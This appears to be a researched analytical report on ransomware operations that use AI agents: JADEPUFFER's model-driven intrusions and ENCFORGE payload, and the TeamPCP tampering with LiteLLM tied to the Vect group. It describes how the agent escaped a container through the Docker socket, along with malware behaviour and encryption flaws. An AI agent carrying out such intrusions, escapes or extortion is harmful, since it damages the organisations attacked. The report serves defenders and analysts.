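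The speed of the repairs makes that unlikely. At 19:34:24 the agent added its Nacos administrator account with a password hash, the scrambled form in which Nacos stores a password. It tried to log in 12 seconds later and failed. At 19:34:48 it tried the default Nacos login and prepared a hash for a simpler password. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it deleted the account and recreated it with a hash computed by a different method. It logged in successfully 11 seconds later.

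Clark thinks the original method produced a blank hash because a helper program could not find the software it needed. The repair changed both the method and the password, so its success does not prove that diagnosis. Still, a person would have struggled to read the error and write 15 lines of suitable code in half a minute. The agent made similar adjustments elsewhere, such as when MinIO returned data in an unexpected format. A conventional script can include fallbacks for failures its author expected, but it would need many to behave like this.

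Even at this speed, a person could have watched the session and approved each step, because pressing a key takes a second or two.

Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the target and then did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the best evidence, since an ordinary scanner would not follow a message written in English. But Clark does not reveal the text or what the agent did, perhaps to avoid warning other attackers, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

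The fourth item, the Bitcoin address, adds little to the case because it fits both explanations, and Clark calls the question "unresolved". Clark also cites the quantity of code, more than 600 distinct programs in a short time, which fits an automated operation.

Sysdig could not identify the model the agent used, according to Silicon Canals, citing TechCrunch. CyberScoop reported evidence of multiple models, apparently because the agent had looked for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, but those keys were among the things it was trying to steal.

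The evidence makes it very likely that a model wrote the programs, ran them and reacted to the results, but it doesn't show that the model planned the crime. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that a person had found the initial credentials. "End-to-end" in Sysdig's report therefore refers to the technical work from the break-in to the ransom note. By late August, the show notes for *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode with two Sysdig researchers, described the case more cautiously as "one of the first" of its kind and mentioned direction by a threat actor.

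Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, objected mainly to how others had reported the attack. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes his complaint that Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but second-hand reports were applying the name to the model. Walton worried that this would shift blame from criminals to their tools and persuade people that AI systems were choosing victims by themselves. He also thought the operator looked like an amateur, because they had let a model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key and had not supplied their own Bitcoin address.

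Walton and Clark both accept that a person directed the model, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Walton's judgement of the operator's skill is plausible, but it depends on whether the key returned to the agent and whether the operator controls the wallet, neither of which is settled. If the operator was an amateur, that would also support one of Clark's main claims, that a person no longer needs much expertise to carry out an attack like this.

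In The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), the security company SOCRadar describes affiliates of the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware groups who had AI agents carry out intrusions while a person reviewed every step. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, so human approval evidently did not prevent them from working at scale. They mostly used remote-access and other internet-facing systems to target these organisations, rather than AI platforms.

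An attack run by an AI agent can leave defenders less time to respond. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, a company that helps organisations recover from attacks, told Muncaster that an agent could reduce several hours of an experienced attacker's work to minutes. He also warned against concentrating on whether an attacker uses AI, because the stolen credentials and destroyed data are the same either way.

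### Whether the Langflow host was a decoy

Several details suggest that the Langflow server was one of Sysdig's own decoys. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", meaning an environment that isolates an intruder from the rest of the machine, and that the system logged the file as a captured artifact. The planted text suggests this even more strongly, because a researcher has a much clearer reason than a company running a production server to leave messages for an attacker's language model to find.

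Sysdig is also known to run decoys with vulnerable copies of Langflow across several cloud providers and regions, as CSO Online's *Attackers exploit critical Langflow RCE within hours as CISA sounds alarm* (2026) describes. According to Clark, the operator returned to the same Langflow server after the July report came out and got in through the same flaw. An ordinary owner would probably have repaired or disconnected the server by then.

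Clark does not confirm in either report that the Langflow server was a decoy. Sysdig's products also record activity on customers' machines, so the server could have been a customer's. That would explain the detailed logs but not the planted text very well, so a decoy is more likely. If it was a decoy, the credentials the attackers collected from Langflow and MinIO were probably bait, and nobody lost anything valuable in that part of the attack. This would also help explain why the root password was not on the host, since a decoy would have had no business connection to the database server.

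The database server looks more like a real organisation's. Clark calls it a production server and its owner a victim, and hides parts of the database names, which would be unnecessary if they were invented. The server also appears to have returned specific errors to the agent and accepted a login. But if the Langflow host was a decoy, the agent used Sysdig's decoy to attack someone else. Operators of decoys usually try to prevent this by restricting outgoing connections. Clark does not explain how the traffic got out, or whether the database server could have been part of the decoy too.

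Sysdig has not named the database server's owner or given its country or industry. The use of Nacos and the search for Chinese cloud credentials weakly suggest a connection to China, but companies elsewhere use Nacos too. Sysdig also has not said whether it warned the owner, whether the owner had backups or whether anyone paid.

In July, The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that no victim, police force or security company other than Sysdig had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), updated in mid-October, still described the report of the attack as a single vendor's account.

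## ENCFORGE, ransomware written for AI model files

In July 2026, JADEPUFFER's operator returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw, this time with a compiled ransomware program called ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 file types, including model weights, checkpoints, vector indexes and training data. Clark, who described it in a second Sysdig report on 20 July, considers it designed for AI infrastructure rather than adapted from a general encryption program. The program seems capable of encrypting model files. Several retellings report that it encrypted a victim's models, but the published evidence does not show this.

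The date of the session is unclear. Clark's introduction mentions 3 July in a sentence that could refer to either Sysdig's first report or the operator's return. The first report is dated 1 July, so 3 July may be when the operator came back. Sysdig's detection rule for ENCFORGE is dated 15 July, so the session was probably no later than that. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that the operator returned "17 days later", but that is the gap between 3 July and the publication of the second report.

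### Evidence for the same operator

Clark's main evidence is the email address in ENCFORGE's ransom note, which matches the one in the note on the database server. This is decent evidence, but anyone could have copied the address after Sysdig published it on 1 July. An imitator out for money would have had little reason to copy it, because the victims would have written to somebody else. A prankster, or someone who wanted to pass for JADEPUFFER, might have used it anyway.

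The technical indicators in Clark's first and second reports also include the same source address for the attacks, though Clark does not stress this match. It is harder to attribute to an imitator, who could have read the address too but would have needed to send traffic through the same machine. Several criminals might share a rented proxy, but it would be quite a coincidence if they also shared an email address. The choice of server is weaker evidence, since anyone scanning the internet for the Langflow flaw could have found it. Overall, a single operator is likely.

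### From the container to the host

Langflow was running in a container on this server. The agent began much as it had before, by identifying the machine and collecting cloud keys, database connection strings and access tokens. It tried the credentials on internal database and cache services, though Clark doesn't report whether any of them worked. It also found the Docker socket, which was available inside the container.

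Docker isolates a container by limiting what its programs can see and do. They normally see the container's own files and running programs instead of the host's, and have reduced privileges. Docker's background service, the daemon, sets these limits when it starts the container. The daemon normally has full control of the host and receives commands through the socket.

An intruder who can't remove the limits on their own container can use the socket to tell the daemon to start another with almost none. The new container can have full privileges, the host's whole disk attached, and a view of all the host's programs, so the intruder can read or change every file on the host. Deshpande points out in *AI as the Weapon* that this requires no vulnerability in Docker. The daemon was working normally, so updating Docker would not have helped.

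Owners usually expose the socket for tools that monitor or manage other containers. According to Clark, Langflow does not need access to it. For programs that do, The Hacker News (2026) recommends using a proxy that passes on only the requests the program needs.

After checking that the socket worked, the agent tried to download ENCFORGE from the attackers' server into the Langflow container, but the file did not arrive, possibly because the agent asked for the wrong filename. When Sysdig's researchers fetched the program themselves, its name began with a dot, which hides a file from ordinary directory listings. The agent had left out the dot, and the researchers got an error when they tried the name that way.

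The agent then wrote and revised a series of Python scripts that used the socket to reach the host. It sent the first one a line at a time, which Clark interprets as a way to make each request look harmless. Later versions relied less on other programs and looked up details of the target container that an earlier version had hard-coded. The last version was meant to copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a test scan, start the encryption and count the locked files.

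Clark counts six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds, but the table in the same report has seven entries, under five file names, spanning 5 minutes and 27 seconds. The difference is unimportant in itself. However, The Hacker News, Deshpande and SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload* all repeat Clark's figures without mentioning it, so they are best read as retellings of Clark's account rather than separate confirmation.

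Clark sees the escape as the agent's answer to the failed download, and as a sign that a language model was making the decisions. The first revision came after only 24 seconds, which supports the idea that a model wrote the scripts. But the escape could not have solved the download problem, because it could move a file from the container to the host only if the file was already in the container. The final script copies ENCFORGE from the same location where the agent had just found it missing. This would work only if the program had arrived in the meantime, and Clark does not describe another download.

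The agent would have needed the escape even if the download had succeeded, because ransomware running inside the Langflow container could have reached only that container's files and any storage the owner had attached to it. The agent had found the socket before the download failed.

### How the program works

Sysdig analysed a copy of ENCFORGE from the attackers' download server. The program is written in the programming language Go and compressed with a common packing tool. None of the threat-intelligence services that Clark checked recognised it. Text inside the program refers to a companion tool for generating keys, which Sysdig does not seem to have obtained.

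By default, ENCFORGE only scans the disk. If the operator switches encryption on, it closes any programs that have the target files open, which could include an inference server using a model. It then encrypts the files, gives them a new extension, leaves ransom notes and deletes itself. If interrupted, it can restart without encrypting the same files twice, which matters mainly to someone who intends to be able to decrypt them later.

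ENCFORGE encrypts files with AES-256, then encrypts the AES key with an RSA-2048 public key built into the program, which is a standard combination. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* says this corrects the mistake in the first attack, where the agent apparently never saved the key. That is true of the design, but nobody has published a successful decryption or shown that the operator has the private key. The title of Clark's report calls ENCFORGE "ransomware built to destroy AI models", which doesn't quite fit, because the operator could decrypt the models if the program works as intended.

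Clark's report is inconsistent about the AES keys. One passage describes a single key for each run of the program, while a table comparing the two attacks has "per-file". This could matter to a victim because of how ENCFORGE uses AES. In counter mode, the cipher does not process the file directly. It turns the key K, a nonce n and a block number i into a stream of random-looking blocks, and the program combines each one with a block of the file, P:

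S(i) = AES(K, n, i)

C(i) = P(i) ⊕ S(i)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of the file wherever the stream has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the file. If the program used the same K and n for two files, both would get the same stream. A victim with a clean copy of one file could then calculate S(i) = C(i) ⊕ P(i) and use it to decrypt the corresponding part of the other. Many organisations keep private models on the same disk as public ones, which they could download again. Competent programmers prevent this attack by using a different nonce for each file. Clark doesn't describe how ENCFORGE chooses its nonces, so it is not known whether it has this weakness.

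In the ransom note, the attackers tell victims to email a unique ID and promise payment instructions and a decryption key within 48 hours. They threaten to delete the key if a victim does not write within seven days. The text that Clark published contains no price or Bitcoin address. The attackers also claim that every victim has a unique key, which would prevent one victim from using a key that another had paid for. Outsiders cannot check this because only one sample is public.

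Clark found no networking code in ENCFORGE and no way for it to upload files. Sysdig also found no leak site, so the attack would be single extortion. An intruder who controls the host could still copy files with another tool before running ENCFORGE, but Clark saw no evidence of that in this session. *ENCFORGE Ransomware* (Srivastav, 2026) does list data theft among the attackers' techniques, but its only source is Sysdig.

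### Why damaging part of a model is enough

ENCFORGE encrypts only selected regions of each file because this is faster than encrypting the whole file. The established ransomware families LockBit and BlackCat do the same. Clark does not specify how large the regions are. Encrypting even a very small region of a model's weights can be enough to make the model unusable, because the model combines its weights in long chains of arithmetic.

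Suppose a tiny model receives the numbers 1, 2 and 1 and has to choose between answers A and B. Its first layer has six weights and calculates two intermediate values:

u = (0.2 × 1) − (0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.3

v = (0.1 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.7

Its second layer has four weights and turns these into a score for each answer:

A = 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5

B = 0.9u − 0.1v = 0.2

The model chooses A. Suppose that ransomware scrambles one of the ten weights, the 0.3 in the first line, and the model software reads the scrambled bits as 4,000,000. The value of u becomes 4,000,000, the score for A becomes about 2,000,000, and the score for B becomes about 3,600,000. The model now chooses B, as it will for almost any input whose last number is positive. The other nine weights are intact but hardly matter, because both scores depend on u.

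Such extreme values are common after encryption. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses eight bits to set the number's size. Trained weights are mostly small fractions, such as 0.02. Encryption makes all the bits effectively random, so about half of the weights become 2 or more, ignoring the sign. Software reads about one in 256 as infinity or as NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN.

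A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in this format. Encrypting one megabyte of it, less than a ten-thousandth of the file, would scramble 500,000 weights and turn about 2,000 of them into infinity or NaN. In most layers, one NaN is enough to ruin the model. It turns one intermediate value into NaN, the next layer mixes that value into all its results, and soon every output is NaN.

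If the encrypted region lies entirely in the model's table of word embeddings, the model may still work on inputs that don't use the damaged entries. If the region covers the start of the file, the software may be unable to load the model at all, because some formats keep an index of the layers there. A long text file with the same damage would lose only the encrypted passages.

Partial encryption may also be harder to notice. Security software often looks for files whose contents suddenly become random, but Deshpande notes that model weights already look fairly random. Deshpande works for Druva, which sells backup software that uses a different detection method.

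### Whether the author designed it for AI targets

ENCFORGE is clearly meant to encrypt AI files. Clark's published list includes the main formats for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, the SafeTensors format used by Hugging Face, GGUF files for running models locally, and indexes made with the vector-search library FAISS.

The program's help text is perhaps better evidence. It explains how an operator can add file types, and its examples are LoRA adapters (small files that adjust a model for a particular task) and an older format for model weights. The Hacker News argues that there would be little reason to mention either in generic ransomware. The examples suggest that the author had AI files in mind when documenting this option as well as when compiling the list of file types.

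Clark's conclusion goes further, however, and other features of the program are evidence against it. Of the about 180 file types on the published list, 13 are for models, one is for vector indexes and eight are for datasets and similar files. Together, these 22 make up about one in eight. Several of them, such as Parquet and DuckDB files, are also common in ordinary data analysis. Clark names five more types, all associated with Apple computers, and leaves out the other 150 or so.

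ENCFORGE tries to close programs including Microsoft's SQL Server, Outlook, Word and OneNote. These usually run on office computers and business database servers, and Outlook is unlikely to be on a machine that trains models. Even the Linux version contains functions that delete Windows' built-in file snapshots and disable its recovery features. Clark concludes that the author compiles the same code for several operating systems. The simplest explanation is that somebody deliberately added AI formats to a general ransomware program.

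Adding them would have taken little effort. If a language model helped write ENCFORGE, which would be unsurprising for this operator, a single request could have produced the list, and the examples in the help text could have come from the same conversation.

ENCFORGE may miss some AI files. FAISS is the only vector-index format on the published list, which does not mention Qdrant or other vector databases. Ollama stores model weights under long hashes with no file extension, so a program that selects files by extension would skip them unless the operator added a matching pattern.

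Clark also argues that the operator's combination of Langflow with ENCFORGE is "no coincidence", since Langflow servers tend to be close to models and vector databases. But a few weeks earlier, the same operator had used the same Langflow flaw to begin attacks on business databases and Nacos settings. Srivastav writes that the attackers searched the server for models and training datasets before deploying ENCFORGE, but Clark's report, which is Srivastav's source, describes them looking only for credentials, internal services and the Docker socket.

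Outside experts have mostly repeated the claim without adding evidence. *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* (Alger, 2026) quotes Shane Barney of Keeper Security, who calls ENCFORGE "designed specifically for the modern AI stack" and says the operator built it between the two attacks. Barney does not say he examined the program. ZeroFox thinks the operator may have had it before the first attack or developed it quickly with AI.

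Sysdig could settle the question by publishing the full list of file types so that others could compare it with the lists in older ransomware. The answer makes little practical difference to someone who runs a model server, because many ransomware programs encrypt everything except the files that the operating system needs. They would lock a model's weights without having a list of AI formats.

### Whether ENCFORGE encrypted any files

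After starting the encryption, the final script waited five seconds, then checked whether it had worked by reading the end of ENCFORGE's log and counting the files with the new extension. Clark published the script but not its output, so The Hacker News concluded that the evidence shows a live attempt at encryption, but not how many model or dataset files ENCFORGE encrypted, if any.

ENCFORGE may never have reached the container, in which case the later steps had nothing to copy or run. Clark published no output from the copying step or the test scan, and the only published result about whether the file arrived is the error message after the failed download. Sysdig got its sample from the attackers' server, not from the host, which would fit a failed delivery but also a successful attack, since ENCFORGE deletes itself afterwards.

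Clark does write that the agent arrived at "a working host-escape", and Sysdig may have unpublished logs that show more. According to Sysdig's detection rule, ENCFORGE writes a particular phrase to its log when it encrypts and renames a file. A log from the server containing that phrase could show that ENCFORGE encrypted files there, but Clark quotes the phrase only from the program itself. The text of the ransom note isn't evidence of encryption either, because the researchers could have extracted it from the program.

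Other accounts are more definite than Sysdig's, though none of them cites any further evidence. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the deployment succeeded on the second attempt. Deshpande writes that the malware encrypted many critical items in the AI stack, including weights and training datasets, and Srivastav also reports that the encryption took place.

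Even if ENCFORGE did run, it may not have harmed anyone. The Langflow server was probably one of Sysdig's decoys, in which case any models on it were probably bait. Sysdig has described only one session and has not named a victim or reported a payment. Clark's estimate of $75,000 to $500,000 for rebuilding a model is a projection for a typical company, not an actual loss.

Clark suspects a wider campaign because the agent gave the encryption run a label that began with "gcp", short for Google Cloud Platform, and ended with "h1". Clark thinks the operator was tracking this machine as one of several targets. That is possible, but a label for one host is weak evidence that there were others. The attackers' download server was also in Google's cloud, so the label may not have referred to the target's location. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large the campaign was and how confident Sysdig was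 in the attribution, but had not received an answer by publication.

### Sightings since July 2026

ZeroFox, using sources up to 7 August, had not seen another group copy JADEPUFFER's attacks or sell a ready-made kit for them. It still considered ENCFORGE a step from a proof of concept to an active campaign, and predicted that other attackers would probably start targeting AI model files within two quarters.

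In late August, the security company NCC Group (2026) took nearly the opposite view, that attacks of this kind had so far served more to demonstrate the technology than to make money. ENCFORGE's design fits ZeroFox's view of the motive better, since a demonstration would not need a seven-day deadline or a way to recover the key. But "active campaign" is a strong term when only one session is known.

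NCC Group counted 894 ransomware cases in July, 22% more than in June, and attributed the rise partly to advances in AI, citing JADEPUFFER as its example. But JADEPUFFER cannot account for much of that increase of about 160 cases, because Sysdig has documented only two JADEPUFFER operations, both launched from the same Langflow server.

No further ENCFORGE attack appears to have become public by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. Many counts of ransomware victims depend on the names that criminals post on leak sites, and Sysdig found no such site for ENCFORGE, so those counts would miss a company that lost its models and kept quiet. However, Sysdig has published digital fingerprints of the program and a rule for recognising related versions, which other security companies have been able to use since July to search their customers' systems.

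## Tampered LiteLLM packages and the Vect ransomware group

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole credentials through LiteLLM without exploiting a flaw in the platform's own code, unlike the attackers in the Langflow cases. The group published two tampered versions of the gateway under LiteLLM's name, each of which also installed a program that collected passwords and keys. Within days, a ransomware group called Vect announced that it would attack the companies TeamPCP had stolen from. The theft is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it led to ransomware, and none of it shows that LiteLLM specifically was the way into an organisation whose files Vect encrypted.

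### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. A scanner has to read nearly everything in the build system, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that this makes a compromised scanner very good at stealing credentials.

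In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured script in Trivy's build system and stole an access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to tamper with the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Build systems usually request this component by a version label, and TeamPCP pointed 76 of the component's 77 labels at malicious code. A project that had used one of those labels for months now ran a program that collected secrets from the build machine. The real scan ran afterwards and gave normal results.

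This tampering is tracked as CVE-2026-33634. CISA added it to the KEV catalog and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a series of updates for the training organisation SANS.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy too. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains why the tampered scanner could do so much damage. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran the compromised one. Every build step shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them. The attack would probably have failed if the developers had pinned the Trivy version or kept the publishing credentials away from the scanner.

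One of those credentials was for PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Someone with a project's PyPI credential can upload a new version directly, without changing the project's public source code. TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering.

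Hartman, citing the security company ReversingLabs, describes the last step slightly differently. In this version, TeamPCP searched the credentials it had already stolen, picked out Dholakia's personal GitHub account and took it over. In both accounts, the theft stems from TeamPCP's earlier attacks on security tools, and both could be true.

Sources disagree on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and Trend Micro both give about three hours, and Snyk puts the block at about 13:38 UTC. The longer estimate seems more likely, because Hartman reports that 72 minutes passed between the discovery of the malware in version 1.82.8 and the block, which is already longer than LiteLLM's estimate. The difference hardly matters to users,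 because LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions, to check whether they were affected.

### What the tampered versions did

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when the LiteLLM gateway started. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran even when the user opened an unrelated Python program.

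The malware looked for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for any model providers the machine used. If it found Amazon credentials in the machine's environment, it used them to request more secrets from Amazon's secret store. It then encrypted the stolen data so that only the thieves could read it, using the same combination of AES and RSA as most ransomware, and sent it to TeamPCP.

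The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. If it had sufficient permissions, it started a container on every machine in the cluster, with full privileges and the host's disk attached, and used it to install a backdoor on the host. JADEPUFFER's agent later used the Docker socket for similar access to a single host.

The backdoor contacted a TeamPCP server about every 50 minutes and ran any program it received. It survived restarts, and removing LiteLLM would not have removed it. TeamPCP could have used it to deliver ransomware, but Trend Micro does not describe the group doing so.

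A programming mistake led to the malware's discovery. The malware started new Python processes as it worked, and in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 each new process started the malware again, until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, investigated after this happened to him while he was testing a code editor plugin that had installed LiteLLM without his asking. Trend Micro thinks the malware might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

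Many production gateways were probably safe, because LiteLLM's official container image uses fixed versions of its components. Neither that image nor LiteLLM's cloud service included the tampered packages. The people at risk were those who had installed or updated LiteLLM from PyPI that day, often on a developer's computer or a build system. Some had never heard of LiteLLM, because another program had installed it. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 1,750 Python packages whose settings would have let them fetch the tampered versions automatically. GitGuardian counted only packages that depended on LiteLLM directly, so the true number is probably higher.

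### The partnership with Vect

Vect sells ransomware as a service. Its developers provide the encryption program, a site for negotiating with victims and a leak site for publishing their data, while affiliates carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. Vect first advertised for affiliates on 31 December 2025. Early applicants paid $250 to join, unless they came from certain former Soviet states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of New “Vect” RaaS Variant*.

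Vect lacked a large supply of victims, and TeamPCP had one. In its announcement, Vect promised to deploy ransomware "across all affected companies that got hit by these attacks". It also promised an affiliate account to every member of BreachForums, a criminal forum with about 300,000 registered users. TeamPCP would supply the stolen access, Vect would supply the ransomware, and forum members would provide the labour.

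Cardiet (2026) argues in *VECT and TeamPCP* that this reverses the usual order of a ransomware attack. Criminals normally choose a company and then look for a way in. TeamPCP targeted popular software packages, collected credentials from whoever installed them, and left the choice of victims until later. Being small or in an unattractive industry therefore offers a company little protection against the credential theft, and an attack may follow months later.

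Cardiet, who works for the security company Vectra AI, describes the plan well, but also writes that Vect went through the stolen credentials and selected its victims, and cites no evidence that this happened. Stealing credentials before choosing victims is also less unusual than it sounds, because attackers who scan the whole internet for vulnerable Langflow servers don't know whose servers they will find either.

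Trend Micro concludes that TeamPCP reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, not because the group set out to attack AI infrastructure. However, TeamPCP had earlier broken into exposed dashboards for Ray, an AI platform, along with other badly configured servers, to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

Vect made the announcement in late March, as Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* says, although Cardiet dates it to 16 April. Hartman described the announcement on 27 March, and Help Net Security quoted it on 30 March in the same words that Cardiet dates to April. It was probably made on 26 or 27 March, because Hartman wrote on 28 March that Vect had been distributing affiliate keys for less than 48 hours. Cardiet also says the arrangement with BreachForums became formal on 16 April, and may have confused a later post about that arrangement with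 the original announcement.

### Whether the stolen credentials led to ransomware

By late April, Vect's leak site listed only two victims. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) attributes both to TeamPCP's attacks, and Sophos reports that the site labelled them "LiteLLM/Trivy Campaign (TeamPCP)". That label is the most specific public link between LiteLLM and Vect, but it comes from criminals who had just advertised the partnership and wanted it to look successful. Neither company names the victims or describes independent evidence of how Vect got in.

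It is also unclear whether the two April entries were new. Infosecurity Magazine had reported two Vect victims, in Brazil and South Africa, that were apparently already on the leak site weeks before TeamPCP tampered with Trivy. If the April entries were new, Vect must have removed the older ones, which ransomware groups sometimes do when a victim pays. If they were the same two companies, the label was false. The names or dates of the entries would settle the question.

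Even if the label is accurate, it does not show that attackers got in through LiteLLM, because Vect put LiteLLM and Trivy under one heading and a company could have lost its credentials through either. An entry on a leak site also does not show that Vect encrypted anything.

Sophos went further in July, writing that at least one "verified" Vect deployment had used credentials from TeamPCP. It did not name the victim, give a date, or explain who had verified the deployment and how. The credentials could have come from any of the packages TeamPCP tampered with, so this claim doesn't establish that they were stolen through LiteLLM either.

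There is some reason to be cautious about the claim's source. In the update of 28 March, Hartman wrote that nobody had confirmed a Vect deployment linked to TeamPCP's credentials, and listed "First confirmed Vect ransomware deployment using TeamPCP-sourced credentials" among the developments to watch for. Two days later, Help Net Security cited Hartman in reporting that such a deployment had already happened, apparently mistaking the item on the watch list for news. Hartman's update of 30 March still recorded no confirmed deployments.

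Sophos' sentence closely resembles the item on Hartman's list, and both use the phrase "TeamPCP-sourced credentials". Sophos may have repeated the mistake, but it investigates ransomware attacks itself, and a real deployment could easily have taken place between the end of March and July. Until Sophos publishes more, the claim is plausible but unsupported. Cardiet's later statement that Sophos "confirmed" a deployment adds no evidence.

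The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a public notice dated 2 July, is the most authoritative source on the campaign. The FBI names LiteLLM among the tools that TeamPCP modified and reports that the group has engaged in extortion, worked with other criminals and published victims' names on a leak site. The notice does not mention Vect or a ransomware deployment, and does not link any particular victim to LiteLLM. It is good evidence of the tampering and the extortion, but not of encryption. Its technical indicators come from a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, so they are not a separate finding.

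The FBI also warns that TeamPCP's associates "are likely to weaponize" the stolen credentials long after the theft. Cardiet quotes this as "will be weaponized", which is more certain than the FBI's wording.

According to Sophos, TeamPCP has denied using Vect's encryption program and said it had only ever used its own ransomware, CipherForce. Vect attacks could still have used credentials from TeamPCP, since the plan was for Vect's affiliates to do the encrypting. TeamPCP also had a reason to distance itself from Vect, because researchers had by then shown that Vect's program was defective. CipherForce's leak site listed six victims in February 2026, before the LiteLLM tampering, so the attackers cannot have entered those companies through the tampered packages.

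Vect claimed that within two months it had recruited 60 affiliates, attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments". No public evidence supports these figures. The two entries on Vect's leak site are not a complete count, because ransomware groups often leave paying victims off their sites.

The evidence of stolen data is much better. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen through LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, as Help Net Security reported. However, a company's domain can appear in such an archive because one employee or supplier had a password for one of its services, so the figure does not mean that TeamPCP broke into that many companies.

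Coverage of the campaign also included several cases that were not ransomware or did not involve LiteLLM. Lapsus$, another group working with TeamPCP, claimed to have stolen three gigabytes of data from the drug company AstraZeneca and released it for free after failing to sell it. Journalists found that parts of the data looked genuine, but AstraZeneca had not commented by 30 March. The software company ownCloud confirmed that the Trivy compromise had affected its build systems but had not harmed customer data. Databricks, a data company, investigated a claim that TeamPCP had broken into its systems and found nothing to support it. Sophos also mentions an AI startup that confirmed in early April that the attacks had affected it. Sophos presents this as TeamPCP carrying out its ransomware threat, but does not report that anyone encrypted the startup's files.

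### Why Vect cannot restore large files

Vect had promised BreachForums members access to its tools, which let Check Point Research use a forum account to get into the affiliate site, build copies of the ransomware and analyze them. Its results, published on 28 April, showed that the copies for Windows, Linux and ESXi, a system that runs many virtual machines on one server, all had the same serious mistake. Sophos credits another security company, Jumpsec, with also describing the mistake that month. Vect denied that there was a problem.

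The program encrypts any file of up to 128 kilobytes in one pass, using a random nonce that it adds to the end of the file. Someone with the key can then decrypt the file.

For a larger file, it encrypts only four pieces, one at the start of each quarter, and each piece is at most 32 kilobytes long. The cipher, ChaCha20, combines each piece P with a stream S made from the key K and a nonce n, much as ENCFORGE does:

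C(1) = P(1) ⊕ S(K, n1)

C(2) = P(2) ⊕ S(K, n2)

C(3) = P(3) ⊕ S(K, n3)

C(4) = P(4) ⊕ S(K, n4)

The program correctly uses a new nonce for each piece, but it stores every nonce in the same 12-byte space in memory. By the time it has encrypted the fourth piece, it has overwritten n1, n2 and n3, so it adds only n4 to the end of the file.

Nobody can decrypt the first three pieces without the missing nonces, even with the correct key. The program does not save these nonces elsewhere or send them to the attackers, and a 12-byte nonce has too many possible values to guess (2^96, or about 8 × 10^28). JADEPUFFER's attack on the Nacos settings had a similar result, but in that case the agent apparently failed to save the key itself.

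Cardiet wrongly describes the error as reusing a single value for every piece. If Vect had done that, the value at the end of the file would have worked for all four pieces, and the attackers could have restored everything.

The damage is also smaller than many descriptions suggest. At most 96 kilobytes of a large file are permanently lost, whatever its size. That is about three quarters of a file just over the 128-kilobyte limit, but 9% of a one-megabyte file and less than 0.01% of a one-gigabyte file. Check Point Research writes that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable, and Cardiet repeats this, but Check Point's own table shows that the program leaves everything outside the four pieces unencrypted.

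Losing 96 kilobytes can still make a large file useless, because the first lost piece is at the beginning, where many formats keep the information needed to read the rest. A damaged database or virtual disk may not open even though nearly all its contents are intact. A specialist might be able to recover much of the data, so a victim without backups should keep the damaged copies.

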